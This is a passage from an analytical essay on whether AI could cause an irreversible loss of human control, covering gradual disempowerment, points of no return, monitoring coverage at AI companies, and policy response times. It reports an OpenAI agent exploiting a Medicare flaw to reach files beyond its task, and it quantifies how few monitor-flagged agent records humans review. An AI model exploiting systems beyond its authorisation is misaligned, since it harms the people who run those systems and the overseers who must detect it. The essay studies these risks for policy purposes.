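Jedlička uses these points to develop the idea of a social singularity. This would happen when people's expectation of a technological singularity, a threshold in AI itself, became strong enough to change how companies develop AI or governments regulate it. The social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one, in which case predicting runaway AI would have helped to avert it.

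The criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues mention protest mainly to explain how a government with AI police could stop it. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would be strong enough to stop gradual disempowerment. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before any unrest.

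Timing probably matters more than either side allows. Screenwriters can strike while studios need their scripts, but the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe weakens that bargaining power, so the same protest may succeed early and fail later. Jedlička points out that the workers now under threat are often highly skilled and may organise better than weavers did, which helps them if they act while they still have bargaining power.

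A group of cautious countries could stop the loop if AI's advantage were modest and mostly benefited customers, but they would come under growing pressure if the advantage let other countries take their business. Suppose the law in some countries requires six of the ten firms to keep human review. At most four firms can then drop it, and each of them would gain 0.5 by bringing it back, so the loop never starts. But in the version where faster firms take business from slower ones, the six firms would only break even while the other four made 3 each. The six would then have a strong incentive to lobby against the law or move abroad.

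### What people and companies have delegated so far

Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, later worked with Sharma, McCain and colleagues on *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looked for signs of disempowerment in individual users. The researchers used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which AI might lead someone to believe something false about reality, adopt a moral judgement that was not really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for more. A few later regretted it and said the messages didn't sound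 like them.

Users gave these conversations higher ratings than average. That suggests a small feedback loop of its own, because companies train AI partly on what users like. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate, so it may reflect a change in who gave feedback.

Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations and could not observe whether anyone had lost influence over a company or a government. They also do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. They do suggest a link to the larger argument. People who let AI make their judgements may win the competition for jobs if they work faster than people who don't, and important work would then express human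 values less and less.

Surveys of how many firms use AI are of limited help here, because they count a firm that uses AI to tidy up its letters the same as one that lets AI choose its staff. Figures on delegated decisions are more relevant. The most detailed ones come from AI companies, which are probably far ahead of most other employers in delegating to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles these companies' disclosures and separates the work that AI agents do from the review of that work and from decisions about it.

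Companies have delegated most of the review to automated monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. People therefore see between one in a million and one in two million of all the records. If the 50 were chosen at random from the flagged records, a problem affecting a tenth of those records would almost certainly show up within a week. A problem affecting one in a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of showing up, and people would never see anything the monitors failed to flag.

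AI companies face pressure to delegate more because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person to respond. Removing all the waiting would make the sessions five times as fast, and Anthropic's competitors can see the same potential gain.

Decision-making has shifted to AI much less. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose to 26% in August, and in their summary Pistillo and colleagues take this as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. They are more cautious in their detailed account, noting that people still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the topic.

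These figures fit the early part of the loop, in which firms delegate because delay is expensive, but they do not show that the firms have lost the ability to stop. A company that lets AI do nearly all its reviewing might keep enough skilled staff to take the work back within a month, while one that delegates much less might find that nobody understands the part it gave away. A firm would have to switch its agents off for a while to find out what its staff could still do.

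## When it becomes too late to act

Humanity can't easily switch off its AI systems to test whether it could still manage without them, so people who fear a loss of control have to work out in advance when their last chance to prevent it will come.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over* (2020) that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could happen years before AI takes political control. He had career plans in mind. For example, someone who spends six years on a doctorate to work on AI safety needs the point of no return to be more than six years away, even if the takeover would come later.

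He gave three examples of how it could be too late while people were still in charge. In the first, developers still keep a superhuman AI agent isolated, but nobody knows how to align it, others will soon release their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. AI might need years to conquer the world, but people could oppose it only with another misaligned AI. In the second, fairly weak systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when there was less opposition. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

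Only the isolated agent requires very advanced AI. The other two examples are also easier to reverse, because political opposition can collapse after an accident or an election.

Kokotajlo quoted Toby Ord, who had made the same point about threats to humanity's survival in general. The effects of climate change, for instance, come long after the emissions that cause them, so Ord recommended focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

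### Whether there is a single date

Kokotajlo added that influence might fade over several years and might already be fading. One commenter objected that Kokotajlo had treated this gradual loss, which the commenter considered the normal case, as an afterthought. The commenter argued that people lose a little of their ability to shape AI with every missed opportunity, and that no single event marks the moment when it all went wrong.

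The reader also pointed out that a point of no return depends on the remedy, as it did with the law and the treaty in the hypothetical timeline. A stronger remedy can be applied later and still work.

Kokotajlo agreed and replied that he had not meant otherwise. His post defines the date for a particular group, relative to the influence that group has now, so the date can still be in the future even if the group had far more influence five years ago.

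Suppose a campaign for a treaty would have a 50% chance of success if it began this year, and each year of delay cuts the remaining chance by a fifth. The chance is about 26% after three years, 20% after four and 10% after seven. No year stands out as a deadline, but a donor who insists on at least a 25% chance has three years to start the campaign, and one who would accept 10% has seven. A single date can be useful for planning a particular project, but it does harm if people give up once it has passed, because a campaign with a 20% chance of success may still be well worth its cost.

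### Russell's two transitions

*AI Has Already Entered the 'Loss of Control' Transition* (Gardels, 2026) reports on a podcast interview in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described two transitions. The later one comes when AI can achieve its objectives whether or not people share them. The earlier one comes when less time remains before that point than people need to solve the control problem, which is how to keep such systems doing what people want. Russell said the earlier transition is much harder to notice, and that most of the people he talks to think it has already happened.

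Gardels writes that Russell thinks AI has now crossed the later threshold too, but in the quotes Russell describes that threshold as still ahead. His evidence that AI has passed the earlier threshold is informal, because it comes from people he talks to, who are not a representative sample of experts.

The earlier transition can pass without anything happening in the world. Suppose the control problem takes eight years to solve. If forecasters expect the later transition in 2040, people must start work by 2032. If forecasters then revise their estimate to 2032, people should have started in 2024. The table shows the position of someone in 2026 and two ways it could improve.

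| Situation | Later transition expected | Years needed for a solution | Last year to start | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2040 | 8 | 2032 | Six years to spare |
| Revised forecast | 2032 | 8 | 2024 | Two years late |
| Revised forecast, but development slows | 2036 | 8 | 2028 | Two years to spare |
| Revised forecast, but research speeds up | 2032 | 5 | 2027 | One year to spare |

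After Russell's earlier transition, people will lose control if development and research both continue as expected. The transition is not a point of no return, though, because they can still change the pace of either.

Both times are also uncertain. Suppose the later transition is equally likely to come in 4, 7 or 14 years, and a solution is equally likely to take 3, 8 or 12. On the middle estimates of 7 and 8 years, it is already too late. But if the two times are independent, the solution comes first in five of the nine equally likely combinations. In practice they may not be independent, since faster progress in AI could also speed up research on controlling it.

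*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a hypothetical AI company that has just built an AI that fully automates programming. The company is working towards one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and must keep the risk of an irreversible loss of control below a ceiling of about 1% a month. Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes just under three months, and the whole reduction takes about 17. It has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development would take at full speed and another 12 before a rival catches up.

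Gan takes the inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the company may have less time than it appears to. If the research is half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes about 34 months and the company can't meet both limits. The company would then have passed Russell's earlier transition on the first day, and would have no way of knowing.

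### Collingridge's dilemma

Kokotajlo's and Russell's arguments both favour starting early, but people who start early know less about what to do. Another of Kokotajlo's readers wrote that people today are trying to shape outcomes they can't see, and that in time they will know more and be able to do more.

David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied technology and society, described this problem in 1980. In a technology's early stages, people could control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the Dilemma of Control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that people know little early on because the technology is still changing, and its effects become clear only once people have built it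 into products and used it widely.

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing those with low fixed costs, and favouring systems in which people can find and fix mistakes quickly and cheaply. He warned against technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, using nuclear power and the US space shuttle as case studies. The largest AI data centres share most of these features. The models that run on them are easier to correct, because a company can withdraw a model within hours if its customers can do without it.

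He also described how expectations can make a technology harder to give up. Energy planners who expect demand to rise build more power stations, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as predicted. AI companies that build data centres to meet expected demand could create some of that demand in the same way.

Expert knowledge can also come late or be wrong because it depends on too few people. In the 1930s, one leading expert's findings resulted in an exposure limit for lead that was wrongly considered safe. This is a concern for AI too, because much of the evidence about the most advanced systems comes from the companies that sell them.

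Genus and Stirling discuss critics who find the contrast between early and late too simple, because people can also steer a technology midway through its development. For AI, this would mean learning from each generation of models before building the next. This works only if developers can learn from one generation in less time than it takes to build the next, and a fast research loop would make that harder. Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who is affected by a technology or how to give those people influence over it.

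### What early action is worth

Economists have studied a similar choice between acting and waiting. In separate 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry argued that people should be slower to develop a natural area irreversibly when they are unsure what it will be worth.

Suppose a dam would bring a region benefits worth 10 but flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. The valley is worth 8 on average, so building the dam at once gives an average gain of 2. Suppose also that people will learn the valley's true value within a year, and that waiting a year would reduce the dam's benefits by 1. If they wait, they are equally likely to build the dam and gain 9 or to keep the valley and gain nothing, so their average gain is 4.5 rather than 2. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls the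 value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value". It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Both sides of the AI debate can use this reasoning, because it supports delaying whichever step is irreversible, whether that is building advanced AI or regulating it. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as can investment in a fishing fleet that has no other use. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to a theory of business investment, in which a company that can't recover the cost of a factory has a reason to wait before building it.

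A simple model shows when it makes sense to act on AI before there is proof. Let *p* be the probability that the threshold is real. If people wait for proof, *q* is the probability that a real threshold passes their last chance to act before the proof arrives, in which case they lose *L*. Acting costs *C*, whether they do it now or later, and always prevents the loss. If they wait, they pay nothing when the threshold isn't real, *L* when it is real and the proof comes too late, and *C* when it is real and the proof comes in time. On average, waiting costs

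p(qL + (1 − q)C)

Acting now costs *C*, so it is the better choice if

C < pqL / (1 − p(1 − q))

With *p* at 0.1, *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 100, acting now is worth any cost below about 5.3. If *q* is 0.05, the limit falls to about 0.55. The table gives the limit for other values, with *L* still at 100.

| Probability that the threshold is real | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
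| 0.1 | 0.55 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 33 | 50 |

Someone who gives the threshold a 50% chance, but expects proof to arrive in time, should accept a loss of up to 4.8 to act now. Someone who gives it a 10% chance, but expects the proof to be late half the time, should accept slightly more. Two people can therefore disagree about early action while largely agreeing about how dangerous AI is, if one expects a clearer warning than the other. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to expect *q* to be high, while decisions that are easy to correct would lower it.

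The model's most important assumption is that acting works. If acting prevented the loss only half the time, whether early or late, each limit in the table would fall by half. The model also assumes that acting does no irreversible harm. But a government might, for instance, use emergency powers over computing to entrench itself. If acting carried a 5% chance of such a permanent harm, also valued at 100, the expected harm would be 5, leaving only 0.3 of the original 5.3 for all other downsides.

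The loss is also hard to measure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, and finds that the amount is extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. It concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under more conservative assumptions.

Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of how much customers might lose if a company acted to reduce the risk. The company does safety research first and then develops AI at its original pace. If the research is only just productive enough for this to work, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value that AI services would have given them over five years. If the research is as productive as Gan assumes, they lose about 4% under the version of the plan that loses them least. These losses look small beside the reduction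 in risk, but the 75% is another judgement from the AI Futures Project. Someone who thought the risk was 5% to begin with would see much less to gain from the plan.

### Proof, disasters and false alarms

The invented model also assumes that proof may arrive if people simply wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some harms become visible only with time, but others appear only when people use a technology more widely, so stopping altogether could leave those harms undiscovered. In this paper's model, a regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how fast a company can scale up its technology and adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. But the model assumes that people can never scale the technology back down, which is part of what the tipping-point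 argument has to establish about AI.

Waiting for proof could mean waiting for a disaster. Russell told his interviewer that the head of one AI company expected no effective government intervention until an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Gardels reports that the executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. If the executive is right, *q* is the chance that the first disaster large enough to convince governments is also too large to recover from.

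Acting without proof, on the other hand, means accepting many false alarms. If *p* is 0.1, nine out of ten early actions guard against a threshold that isn't there. They can still be worthwhile, just as insuring a house is sensible even though it will probably never burn down. But people who have acted on several false alarms may ignore a true warning. If the damage each false alarm does to credibility is valued at 1, the largest sacrifice worth making to act now falls from 5.3 to about 4.3.

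It is also hard to tell which warnings were mistaken. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since trained much more powerful ones, and people have not lost collective control so far. But a danger with a 10% probability usually doesn't happen, so this outcome is weak evidence against anyone who gave a figure that low. It is much stronger evidence against someone who was nearly certain of disaster.

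### Whether a loss of control could be permanent

Some researchers think that a loss of control could last as long as civilisation does. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research organisation Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. Institutions run by AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

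Part of the argument depends on digital error correction. Suppose a computer stores nine copies of a set of rules, and each has a 1% chance of being damaged before the next check. As long as most of the copies are intact, the computer can use them to restore the rest. If the damage is independent, the chance that most of the copies are damaged is about one in 80 million.

Karnofsky argues in *Weak Point in “Most Important Century”* that no dictator has managed to keep a society from changing because rulers age and die, new generations bring new values, governments can't monitor everyone, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology could remove all these sources of change, most obviously if people lived as digital minds on servers that a government controlled. The government could watch everything they did and reset their world whenever something important changed.

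But it could still face attack from outside, as the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out in response to Karnofsky's earlier writing. Karnofsky accepts that technology is less likely to remove this source of change, but suggests that competition might end anyway if the first country to develop the technology gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easier to defend than to attack. The first possibility depends on an intelligence explosion, and the other two are even more speculative. He also thinks continued competition could predictably end with the most productive and aggressive beings taking over, in which case people would lose collective control even though no ruler had locked anything in.

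Karnofsky adds that a society without lock-in can always choose it later, but may never be able to leave once it has. If the chance of choosing lock-in were 1% per century, it would reach 63% over 100 centuries. But by the same arithmetic, a locked-in society with a 1% chance per century of breaking down would be more likely than not to end within 70 centuries. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep that risk to about one in 14,000 per century. Error correction might protect its rules against random damage that well, but it wouldn't help if an attacker found a flaw that all the copies shared, or if following the rules led to disaster in a situation their designers had not foreseen.

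Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and says he is far from confident in his reasoning. He thinks most of the case holds without it, because people would still have only one chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. The fourth premise of the tipping-point argument doesn't depend on eternal lock-in either, since a loss of control that lasted 200 years would be permanent for everyone alive when it began.

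Counting losses that last forever can also distort the decision. If the loss includes everything that future generations might have had, *L* could be a billion instead of 100. With *q* at 0.5, even a one-in-a-million chance that the threshold is real would justify a cost of up to 500. Many far-fetched dangers could pass that test, so the case for early action is more persuasive when it depends on losses people could suffer within a lifetime or two.

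## What it means for society to be unprepared

Early action makes sense only if people would otherwise deal with a danger too late. The sixth premise of the tipping-point argument is that people would deal with the dangers of AI too late, because society is unprepared for it. People who call society unprepared often don't specify what being prepared would look like, so nobody can check whether they are right.

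In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" to describe how laws and customs change later than tools and machines. One of his examples was workplace injuries. By about 1870, American factories and railways were injuring many workers, but courts still applied rules from the age of small workshops, which made it hard for injured workers to win compensation from their employers. States began to pass effective compensation laws only around 1910.

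In Ogburn's example, the law did catch up, though about 40 years late. A lag is more dangerous if people can't repair the damage it causes, or if the technology has changed again by the time the law catches up. By one testable definition, society is unprepared for a threat if it would do serious harm before people could notice it, decide what to do, act and enforce the decision. A country can therefore be ready for one threat from AI and unready for another.

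*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's readiness with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability includes conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity includes whatever helps immediately after a shock, such as emergency health services. Adaptive capacity includes slower measures, such as training more security specialists. In a trial on Australia, the researchers found several things the country could improve, including how well government agencies follow good cybersecurity practice. But they couldn't tell whether Australia was adequately prepared, because nobody has defined what would be adequate. One possible standard would be whether people can respond before a threat does harm.

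### How much can change in three years

According to Chan and colleagues, METR's time horizon for AI tasks doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled every three months since 2024. If a legislature takes three years to write a law, pass it and bring it into force, the time horizon would grow about 35-fold in that period at the earlier pace and 4,096-fold at the more recent one.

If legislators began work when AI could do tasks that take a person an hour, then at the four-month rate it could do tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by the time they finished. The harm AI could do would not necessarily grow in proportion. An AI system that can do three months of bookkeeping may be no more dangerous than one that can do an hour of it. Short tasks can also do harm, as when a scammer uses AI to imitate a relative's voice in a brief phone call. Harm also depends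 on how many people use AI, what they want to do with it, what else they need to do it, and how good the defences are. It can also rise suddenly, because instructions for making a weapon may be useless until someone works out the last missing step.

Some laws also go out of date faster than others. A law that lists dangerous AI abilities may be obsolete by the time it takes effect, while one that requires companies to report break-ins within three days should last longer, because it applies whatever the AI can do.

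### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines that all the discoveries and inventions of the century after 1925 had arrived in ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested the first atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

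The same history would not just happen faster, because people would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed, and elections would still be years apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second way to picture the change, in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a compression is more likely than not once AI can replace human researchers, even if the software loop does not sustain itself. They say it would force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, which they call grand challenges. Misaligned AI taking control is only one of them. People would also have to deal with engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones and rulers whose automated armies never refuse an order. They would have to decide who may claim resources in space, and whether digital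 minds have rights. Some challenges are opportunities that people could miss, such as using AI to check facts or find agreements between rivals.

A sceptic could say that people should work only on aligning AI and leave everything else for later. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in searching harder for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster. They also expect nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait.

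Some dangers would arrive before the AI that could help with them. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that other people had hoped to ask for help. Some remedies also take years, however good the AI's advice is, because countries have to negotiate treaties and voters have to wait for the next election.

Other remedies are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so both could gain by agreeing now that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree. This is the least practical of the three arguments, because the loser would have no way to make the winner keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such commitments credible is very challenging.

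Their other proposals are more modest. One is for governments to change the rules that, in 2025, made it hard for American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects to use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Another is for governments to agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that they don't miss it because each step looks small. But someone would have to measure that share, and at present the figures come from AI companies.

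### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Many proposals for making advanced AI safe try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gets harder as training gets cheaper. The computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

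Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm expected from AI capabilities that people already have. They divide these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff contact details private or punishing offenders. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the files. Remedy limits the damage after a theft, for instance by having false documents already planted among the real ones.

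They apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Governments could forbid automated decisions in critical roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, require a person to approve the most important decisions, and remove AI from positions where it does harm. The last measure works only if someone still knows how to do the job, as the example of the firms with retired reviewers showed. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples and make no claims about how well any would work.

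Knowing about a danger doesn't guarantee a quick response. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood. A society also needs institutions that can act on what it knows, and sometimes the agreement of other countries.

AI can also speed up some threats more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Suppose a new virus starts with ten cases and the number of people infected doubles every week. Designing a vaccine takes ten weeks, and making and giving it takes another 20. Without AI, the virus has time to infect everyone on Earth. Even if AI reduces the design work to a single day, the response still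 takes about 20 weeks, and by then about ten million people have been infected.

Chan and colleagues think cybersecurity may be different, because attack and defence both consist largely of software and could both speed up. Even there, people can slow the defence down. An organisation may have to test a repair and find a convenient time to install it, while an attacker can start at once.

### How quickly people responded in 2026

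A break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long a problem can go unnoticed. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent couldn't get the figures in the normal way, so it exploited a flaw in Medicare's statistics service. It reached internal files but no individual patient records.

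Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in November. OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI found out on 12 August, 54 days later, and waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Nobody there saw the email for about 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public account on 24 September, more than three months after the break-in.

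At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and admitted this was a mistake. He called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, but agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email. The government was considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents. Such a law could have eliminated most of the 29-day wait, but could not have shortened the 54 days before it.

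The harm in this case was small, and one incident isn't enough to judge how well governments usually detect intruders. But it probably wasn't an isolated failure. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents.

Deciding what to do about AI took much longer than noticing it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still working on the Act, and they added rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk uses of AI were not due to begin until August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law came into force that postponed them to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal, long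 enough for a quantity that doubled every four months to grow almost a million-fold.

The same amending law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law came into force. Legislators can apparently move faster when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone will defend the practice, but the risks in the tipping-point argument are disputed and not obvious.

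New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of the most advanced AI, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A year's notice is short for legislation, but long enough for three doublings at the four-month rate. Chan and colleagues also find that current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify what companies must report. Governments could therefore enforce these laws fully and still not learn that AI research had begun to accelerate itself.

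Nobody can enforce a rule before it takes effect, and older laws may not cover what AI agents do. At the time of the October inquiry, the Australian government was still considering whether the Medicare break-in had violated any law. Information Age reports that the government planned an AI safety law for 2027.

### Responding faster or slowing development

People can reduce the gap by responding faster or by slowing AI development. If a response takes time *T* and a quantity doubles every *D*, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) before the response is complete.

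| Time needed to respond | Growth if the quantity doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold | 8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |

Cutting a three-year response to one year reduces the growth during that response from 512-fold to 8-fold, and tripling the doubling time has the same effect. A faster response lets people keep the benefits of rapid progress, but it leaves less time for debate, and some steps, such as building vaccine factories, are hard to speed up. Slowing development gives people more time to deal with every danger, including ones nobody has thought of. But it delays benefits such as new medicines, and it works only if a company's rivals also slow down or are too far behind to take advantage.

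Chan and colleagues recommend preparing for both. Their first priority is visibility. Companies would give governments and outside auditors standardised reports on how much of their research is done by AI, and independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. The second is tools for steering and slowing the research. Governments might limit how far capabilities can rise in a given period, or develop ways to pause particular research in a data centre. The third is adaptation, which includes emergency plans, better medical defences against biological attacks and AI tools that help officials work faster.

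MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that starting an intelligence explosion sooner could slow it down. If companies make more of the possible software improvements now, automated researchers will have fewer left to find, and progress may peak at a lower speed. But starting sooner also leaves people less time to prepare beforehand, so it helps only if they learn more from the longer, slower explosion than they would have by waiting.

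Some AI company leaders also support slowing down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Evaluators could help outsiders notice problems sooner, but they would not slow development by themselves. Slowing it would require agreement between competitors, who have reasons to distrust one another. Leading companies may also benefit from a slowdown if it prevents newer rivals from catching up.

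Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement, but not that it would keep doing so while rivals took its customers.

President Donald Trump rejected new restrictions more bluntly, saying, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord, which the Associated Press described as self-policing, is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. If the companies honour it, auditors may notice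 some dangers earlier, but the companies will still decide how fast to develop AI.

### Defensive AI, guesswork and emergency powers

This account of the gap may be too gloomy, because AI can also help people respond. OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, far more than human reviewers could read, for signs of misbehaving agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI could also draft laws, forecast their effects and help rivals find terms they can both accept. Bernardi and colleagues add that the best AI models are usually ahead of publicly available ones, so companies could give defenders early access to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

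That advantage lasts only until attackers get similar AI. If they get it four months after a hospital does, but the hospital takes six months to repair its systems, the hospital is exposed for two months. In the Medicare case, the defender had no lead because the intruder was an agent belonging to a frontier AI company. AI is therefore likely to help most against digital threats, provided that organisations install repairs quickly, and less against threats that people have to counter with factories, clinics or negotiations.

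Critics can also object that preparing for unknown harms is guesswork. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede much of this, saying that even someone who tried hard in 1925 to predict the next century's problems would not have come close to foreseeing many of them. If so, it is also hard to know how unprepared society is, because nobody can compare its defences with threats nobody has imagined.

But some measures are useful against many threats. Backup power protects a hospital from storms as well as from cyberattacks. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections, a remedy that works whether someone manipulated voters with AI or stuffed the ballot boxes. A requirement to report incidents helps even when nobody predicted the incident. The objection is stronger against detailed rules for distant possibilities, such as the legal rights of digital minds. On those, MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly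 recommend research.

Powers to slow AI could also become dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except a favoured one. A government that uses surveillance to find people making biological weapons can also use it to find dissidents. Governments tend to get such powers after a disaster, when legislators are in a hurry and few people want to argue for limits.

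This is a reason to define the powers in advance and keep them narrow. For example, a law could let a government pause specified research for 30 days if a court approves first. Getting approval would probably not take long. If the court took two weeks, even a quantity that doubled every month would grow by less than 40% in that time.

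## What earlier technological transitions are said to show

How long people have to prepare for AI depends on how quickly it changes society. Nobody can measure that in advance, so writers pick an earlier technology and infer that AI will follow the same pattern. Their choice of technology can determine their conclusion. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology when discussing risk, with the Industrial Revolution when discussing work, and with personal computers and the internet when discussing continuity. Depending on which comparison they read, someone would expect anything from treaties and inspectors to more new consumer devices.

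### Inventions and revolutions

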